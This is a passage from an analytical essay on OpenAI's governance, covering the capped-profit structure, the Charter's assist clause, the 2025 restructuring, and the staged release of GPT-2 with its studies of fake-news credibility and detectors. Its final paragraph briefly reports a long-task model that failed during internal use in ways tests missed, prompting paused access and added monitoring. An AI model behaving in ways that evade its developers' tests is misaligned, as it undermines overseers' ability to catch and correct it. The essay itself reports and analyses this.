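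The cap also limited only financial returns, and in a fast takeoff an owner with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't need dividends. People worried about an AGI dictatorship therefore had more reason to care about who controlled the company. OpenAI gave that control to the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Of the eight directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were employees. The other five were Karnofsky, Zilis, the technology executives Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was an investor.

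All investors and employees signed agreements that opened with a large purple warning box and put the company's duty to the Charter first, even if the signers lost their whole stake. This gave the Charter a legal force that it didn't have as a web page. In a message he drafted for Musk in October 2022, Altman added that the structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Directors might not be able to use such a drastic power in practice, since in November 2023 they dismissed Altman but couldn't prevent his return.

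### What changed between draft and announcement

Altman had sent Musk a draft on 6 March, five days before OpenAI published the announcement. Three of the differences between the draft and the published version bear on why OpenAI made the change.

| Subject | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| The danger of AGI | "We are concerned about AGI's potential to cause rapid change" | The same concern, after a new sentence about AGI solving "planetary-scale problems" |
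| Why the nonprofit wasn't enough | OpenAI hadn't managed to raise that much money as a nonprofit, and feared that becoming a for-profit would mean giving up its mission | OpenAI wanted to raise more capital, and no existing legal structure struck the right balance |
| Income before AGI | Open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing" | No mention of licensing |

The sentence about rapid change stayed almost the same. Brockman, who wrote the announcement with Sutskever, had told Congress nine months earlier that rapid change was the core danger of AGI. The sentence gives three ways this danger might arise: machines pursue goals that their operators specified badly, malicious people subvert working systems, or an "out-of-control economy" grows without improving anyone's life. All three would also be bad if they took thirty years, and none requires a machine that improves itself.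 The sentence is compatible with a fear of a fast takeoff, but it does not forecast one.

The cut about money matters more. In the draft, OpenAI admitted that it had tried and failed to raise enough as a nonprofit, and that it had feared what becoming a company might do to its mission. The published version mentioned that OpenAI needed billions of dollars, but not that its leaders had been afraid. The line about licensing was also relevant, because on 22 July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026).

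### Who decides, and who pays

Critics immediately contrasted the capped-profit company with the OpenAI of 2015. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, recalled that OpenAI had begun as "a valiant stand" against the idea that giant corporations must control powerful technology. Vice's *OpenAI’s Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* cited a Wired report that the new structure was an effort to compete with corporate laboratories such as DeepMind.

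The critics were right that OpenAI made the change because it needed capital. OpenAI said so in the announcement, and the emails support it, from Sutskever's hardware forecast to Musk's demand for billions. OpenAI answers that it needed the money to achieve its mission at all, and that it chose a structure designed to protect that mission. In his 2022 message to Musk, Altman wrote that they had seen "no alternative" that would raise the capital and still preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity". OpenAI created a company because it needed money, but the founders' fears explain why it capped profits and put a nonprofit in charge, which investors would hardly have asked for.

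OpenAI had a weaker answer to the complaint that it was judging its own case. Its directors decided whether a competitor was careful, whether it was close to AGI, and whether OpenAI's own systems had reached AGI. The last decision was worth a lot of money. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's deal gave it access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that AI could outsmart humans. So the board had commercial reasons to find that its own systems had reached AGI and that a competitor's were nowhere near it. Directors with a financial stake couldn't vote on conflicts of interest, which helped, but a director with no shares may still want their own laboratory to win.

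Microsoft may also have had the power to stop OpenAI from keeping its promise. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation in The New Yorker, reported that Amodei's notes show him pushing for a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter. According to the report, the clause was his top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations, and he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. This account is second-hand and rests on the notes of a man who went on to found a competitor. If it is right, then from July 2019 OpenAI needed the consent of Microsoft, which had just invested $1 billion in it, to keep its most demanding promise.

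OpenAI's commitment was softer in the announcement of OpenAI LP than in the Charter. In the Charter, OpenAI committed itself to stop competing and start assisting, which would mean helping a competitor win. In the announcement, it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors got nothing. A merger would need the other organization's agreement and might leave OpenAI's managers in charge.

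### After the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The Foundation held 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft 27 per cent. At OpenAI's 2025 valuation of $300 billion, anyone who had invested when it was worth $3 billion or less would have been close to the hundredfold cap, before allowing for later share sales. The Economist had reported in 2023 that a change in the rules would raise the cap.

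How much the nonprofit lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Call the total that investors and employees could have received under their caps C, and the total value of the company V. The nonprofit's share of the value was then:

under the caps = (V − C) ÷ V

The new arrangement gives it 26 per cent whatever the value, ignoring later share issues and any rights to extra shares.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share now |
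|---|---|---|
| Equal to C | 0% | 26% |
| 1.35 × C | 26% | 26% |
| 10 × C | 90% | 26% |
| 100 × C | 99% | 26% |

If OpenAI turns out to be merely a very successful company, the Foundation may be better off. But in 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. The bottom row of the table shows that case, in which the nonprofit's share falls from nearly everything to about a quarter. DW reported that at the trial in May 2026 Altman denied trying to "steal a charity" and said he hoped that as OpenAI did well, "the nonprofit will do even better". Going by the table, he could be right if OpenAI becomes moderately valuable but wrong if it achieves what it set out to do.

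Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control of the new corporation. OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports that Delaware obtained commitments that only the nonprofit may appoint and remove the corporation's directors, that the corporation must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders, and that the attorney general gets advance notice of major changes in governance. Campaigners who had opposed the first proposal counted 20 concessions in the two states. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), they called the outcome a substantial improvement on that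 proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

The attorneys general are outsiders with legal powers, and neither the Charter nor OpenAI LP had provided for such outsiders. But OpenAI describes the new corporation as bound to its stated mission, which is much shorter than the Charter that the 2019 paperwork put first. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the nonprofit's yearly tax filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI had cut the statement to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety. That sentence also doesn't oblige OpenAI to help a competitor.

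In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He went further than the Charter on one point, writing that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, rather than AI laboratories alone. That same month, according to Euronews (2026), he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Musk had used the same image against DeepMind in 2015.

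The assist clause isn't among the principles. The closest is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he didn't promise to stop competing. One advantage of this version is that it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead, a case in which the assist clause required nothing. However, it has no trigger, while the assist clause had at least a vague one.

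Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't mention the Charter or explain what had happened to the clause. Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Yet the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause intact. That same month, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that the five principles guide its work. OpenAI therefore had two sets of commitments, and only the older one included a promise to step aside. The Charter's definition of AGI had also lost its commercial importance by then. Willison noted on 27 April that the provision ending Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI reached AGI appeared to have lapsed that day.

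OpenAI has apparently never invoked the assist clause, though others have argued that it should. An essay summarised in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* argues that Anthropic is a value-aligned, safety-conscious project, so OpenAI should stop competing with it and help it. If Tech Brew's account is right, the clause would then benefit the man who had pressed hardest for it. But a good safety culture meets only part of the clause's condition. Anthropic would also have to be close to AGI and likely to get there before OpenAI, and OpenAI would decide whether it was.

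Even if OpenAI were willing, it would now have to consider antitrust law. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. An agreement with a single competitor to "stop competing" would be a much easier target. The companies could submit a full merger to the antitrust authorities for approval, but the review might take up much of the two years that the Charter's trigger allows.

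## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, ten months after the Charter. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text and can therefore continue any opening a user types in. OpenAI had already kept its Dota 2 program private, but GPT-2 was the first model it publicly withheld on safety grounds.

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. It was essentially a bigger version of the first GPT, with more than ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. On popular subjects such as Brexit, about half of the passages it wrote were reasonable. At other times it changed the subject for no reason or described fires burning under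 water.

### Four models in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In February it published a technical paper and the smallest model. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public model | Also released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
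| August | 774 million | A report on the release, a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, an updated report |

In February OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but it didn't commit to releasing the larger models. In May it began to call the process a staged release and to share the two largest models privately with outside researchers. Under the standard agreement, partners had to show OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them, and OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. That is a sensible rule for research on propaganda, but it gave the company a veto over studies that would inform its own decision about release.

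### Spam, fake news and practice

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. People were already doing all of this by hand, and the model would make it cheaper. The announcement contains nothing about AGI or machines that improve themselves.

OpenAI also wanted to practise limiting what it published. It quoted the Charter's line about publishing less and wrote that GPT-2 might represent "the early beginnings" of the concerns behind that line. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and hoped that AI researchers would develop rules for publication like those that biologists and security experts had long debated. By November other organisations had released larger language models, so holding GPT-2 back could no longer prevent much. OpenAI said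 it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

Sutskever co-wrote the announcement with six others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark. In January 2016 he had told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as AI came nearer, because someone could use published research to build an unsafe AI, which would then take off. OpenAI did become less open in 2019, but over a different danger, that someone would use a finished model to write spam.

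These dangers call for withholding different things. Anyone afraid of a hard takeoff should withhold the method, since one weak model matters little. OpenAI published a paper on the method and withheld the model. It also withheld the training code and data, which made copying harder, but students still managed it. The policy is closer to the answer Brockman drafted for Wired in March 2016, that OpenAI might delay sharing something dangerous. A plan to spend nine months watching what people do with smaller models makes sense only if nothing drastic is likely to happen in that time.

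### What the studies found

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) collected the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the release. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first experiment, each model wrote 20 continuations of a real New York Times article, and a person picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those of the two larger models about 75 per cent. In August OpenAI reported figures of 72 per cent for GPT-2 and 83 per cent for real articles for one group of readers. Because a person had already discarded most of the bad stories, the results show what a propagandist willing to sort through the model's output could get from it.

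The second experiment removed the human editor. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 stories about a North Korean ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

| Model | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
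| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

A score of 6.91 works out to just under 3 out of 4 per question. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. One complained that the United States and North Korea had apparently fought two long nuclear wars. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought the author wasn't human.

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said that this made it more inclined to release the largest. This reasoning is fair but incomplete, because the gap was small partly as a result of OpenAI's own release of the 774-million-parameter model three months earlier. The largest model scored 0.84 points higher than the best model OpenAI had made public by July, a significant difference. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one can end up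 releasing a very dangerous model through a series of small steps.

OpenAI's detectors did worse as the models grew. A simple detector based on the frequency of words and word pairs correctly classified 88 per cent of texts when the fakes came from the smallest model and 74 per cent when they came from the largest. Guessing would have got 50 per cent. A much better detector, based on another language model, reached about 95 per cent on the largest. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9 per cent or more. For example, if a website got a million posts and machines wrote 1 per cent of them, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 that people wrote.

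Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and it produced fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of it. But it almost never labeled human writing as machine-generated, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be good reason to suspect a network of accounts.

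To look for actual misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't see what criminal groups or governments were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The search was therefore reassuring about amateurs using the smaller models, but it provided little evidence about the largest one, which OpenAI had given to only a few partners.

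### The objections

*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demonstration of the model while withholding it from other researchers. It also made the announcement less than four weeks before launching its capped-profit company, when it badly needed investors. None of this shows that the worry was fake. OpenAI spent the next nine months on partnerships and detectors, which it had no need to do if it only wanted headlines, though a company can be sincerely worried and also enjoy the attention.

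A critic quoted in the encyclopedia article *GPT 2* compared the model with Photoshop, saying that anyone can fake a photograph, yet society has survived precisely "because everyone knows about Photoshop." The Gradient's essay *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

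The Photoshop argument is a good reason to tell the public what language models can do, which OpenAI could do without releasing the largest model. The argument also depends on people already knowing about the technology. In the autumn of 2019, the readers in the Cornell study evidently didn't expect a machine to write the news, so they still lacked the protection that this knowledge would give them.

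Not all the critics were so sure. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

Other researchers objected that science depends on checking one another's results. *How to Share Dangerous AI* claimed that GPT-2 was impossible to replicate without the code and training details, but then reported that two graduate students had done so.

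### The copies

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown University students, and their colleagues released a model the same size as the largest GPT-2. This was six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and about three months before it released the full version. Neither student had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* explains that the group adapted the published code of GROVER, a model that generates and detects fake news, and collected web pages by following OpenAI's description. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it.

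The students who copied GPT-2 argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that large language models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text. Their work addressed only part of the complaint about reproducibility. It showed that other people could build a GPT-2, and the copy predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. But the students couldn't find out whether they had filtered their data in the same way, and OpenAI's researchers didn't respond to their questions, so they couldn't check every detail of OpenAI's work.

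Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also rebuilt the model by June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he called Google's documentation a "Kafkaesque nightmare". He intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

OpenAI had predicted in February that some researchers would be able to copy its results, and claimed only that its policy would limit how many did so at first and give people time to talk. About six months later, a public copy appeared while OpenAI was still studying the original. In Scott Alexander's terms, Dr Good's lead ended before his tests did. This did no visible harm because GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous. If it had been, one student's change of mind about publishing would have been a poor safeguard, since anyone else could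 still publish.

The six-month figure can also vary. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service in 2022 before releasing the model, but the model leaked after 12 days. Copying also gets cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Karpathy's software could train the smallest GPT-2 at that price.

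### Later judgements

When the largest model came out, the press was mostly amused, to judge by The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Some researchers took staged release more seriously. The developers of GROVER had also released their models in steps. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outsiders audit models during a staged release and that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing it if they reported something unflattering. Such a board would have fixed a weakness in OpenAI's 2019 release, for which the company chose its own partners.

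Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. In the passage quoted by Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, he borrowed the finance saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. He meant that one can be right about what will happen and still be very unlikely to get the timing right.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI gave a new explanation for its caution with GPT-2. It wrote that it used to see AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. If progress works like that, a laboratory can only practise for the moment by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected steady progress, in which a laboratory makes the next system safe by learning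 from people using the current one. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version of the post with the harsher phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power".

Miles Brundage rejected this account. He had reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015, worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research. He asked what part of the caution had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous and answered, "None of it." In posts on X that Nolan reported, he said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, the same approach it now claimed to have discovered. He feared that the new account would lead people to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they slowed down.

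The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. They discuss spam and propaganda, and the method of judging larger models by what happens with smaller ones assumes that progress is fairly smooth. But they also show that OpenAI was practising for more dangerous systems, which some of the people involved may privately have expected to arrive suddenly. Sutskever had forecast in 2017 that a laboratory might wake up to AGI one morning. Both sides also had a stake in their accounts, since Brundage had helped to make the decision and OpenAI had products to release in 2025. Even if OpenAI's account is right, it concerns AGI arriving suddenly, not a fast takeoff afterwards.

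Thezvi thought that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. Nobody in February 2019 knew what people would do with the model, and OpenAI could not take it back once it had published it. He supported releasing models gradually but thought this was useful only if developers also used the process to work out when to stop. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that gradual release works best when each model differs only slightly from the last. That was roughly true of the four GPT-2 models, which shared a design and were each two to three times the size of the one before, but it may not be true of later systems.

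OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways that the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then let some staff use the model again. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". In 2019, though, the danger was what outsiders might do with GPT-2 after its release, whereas the newer model caused trouble while only OpenAI's staff were using it.
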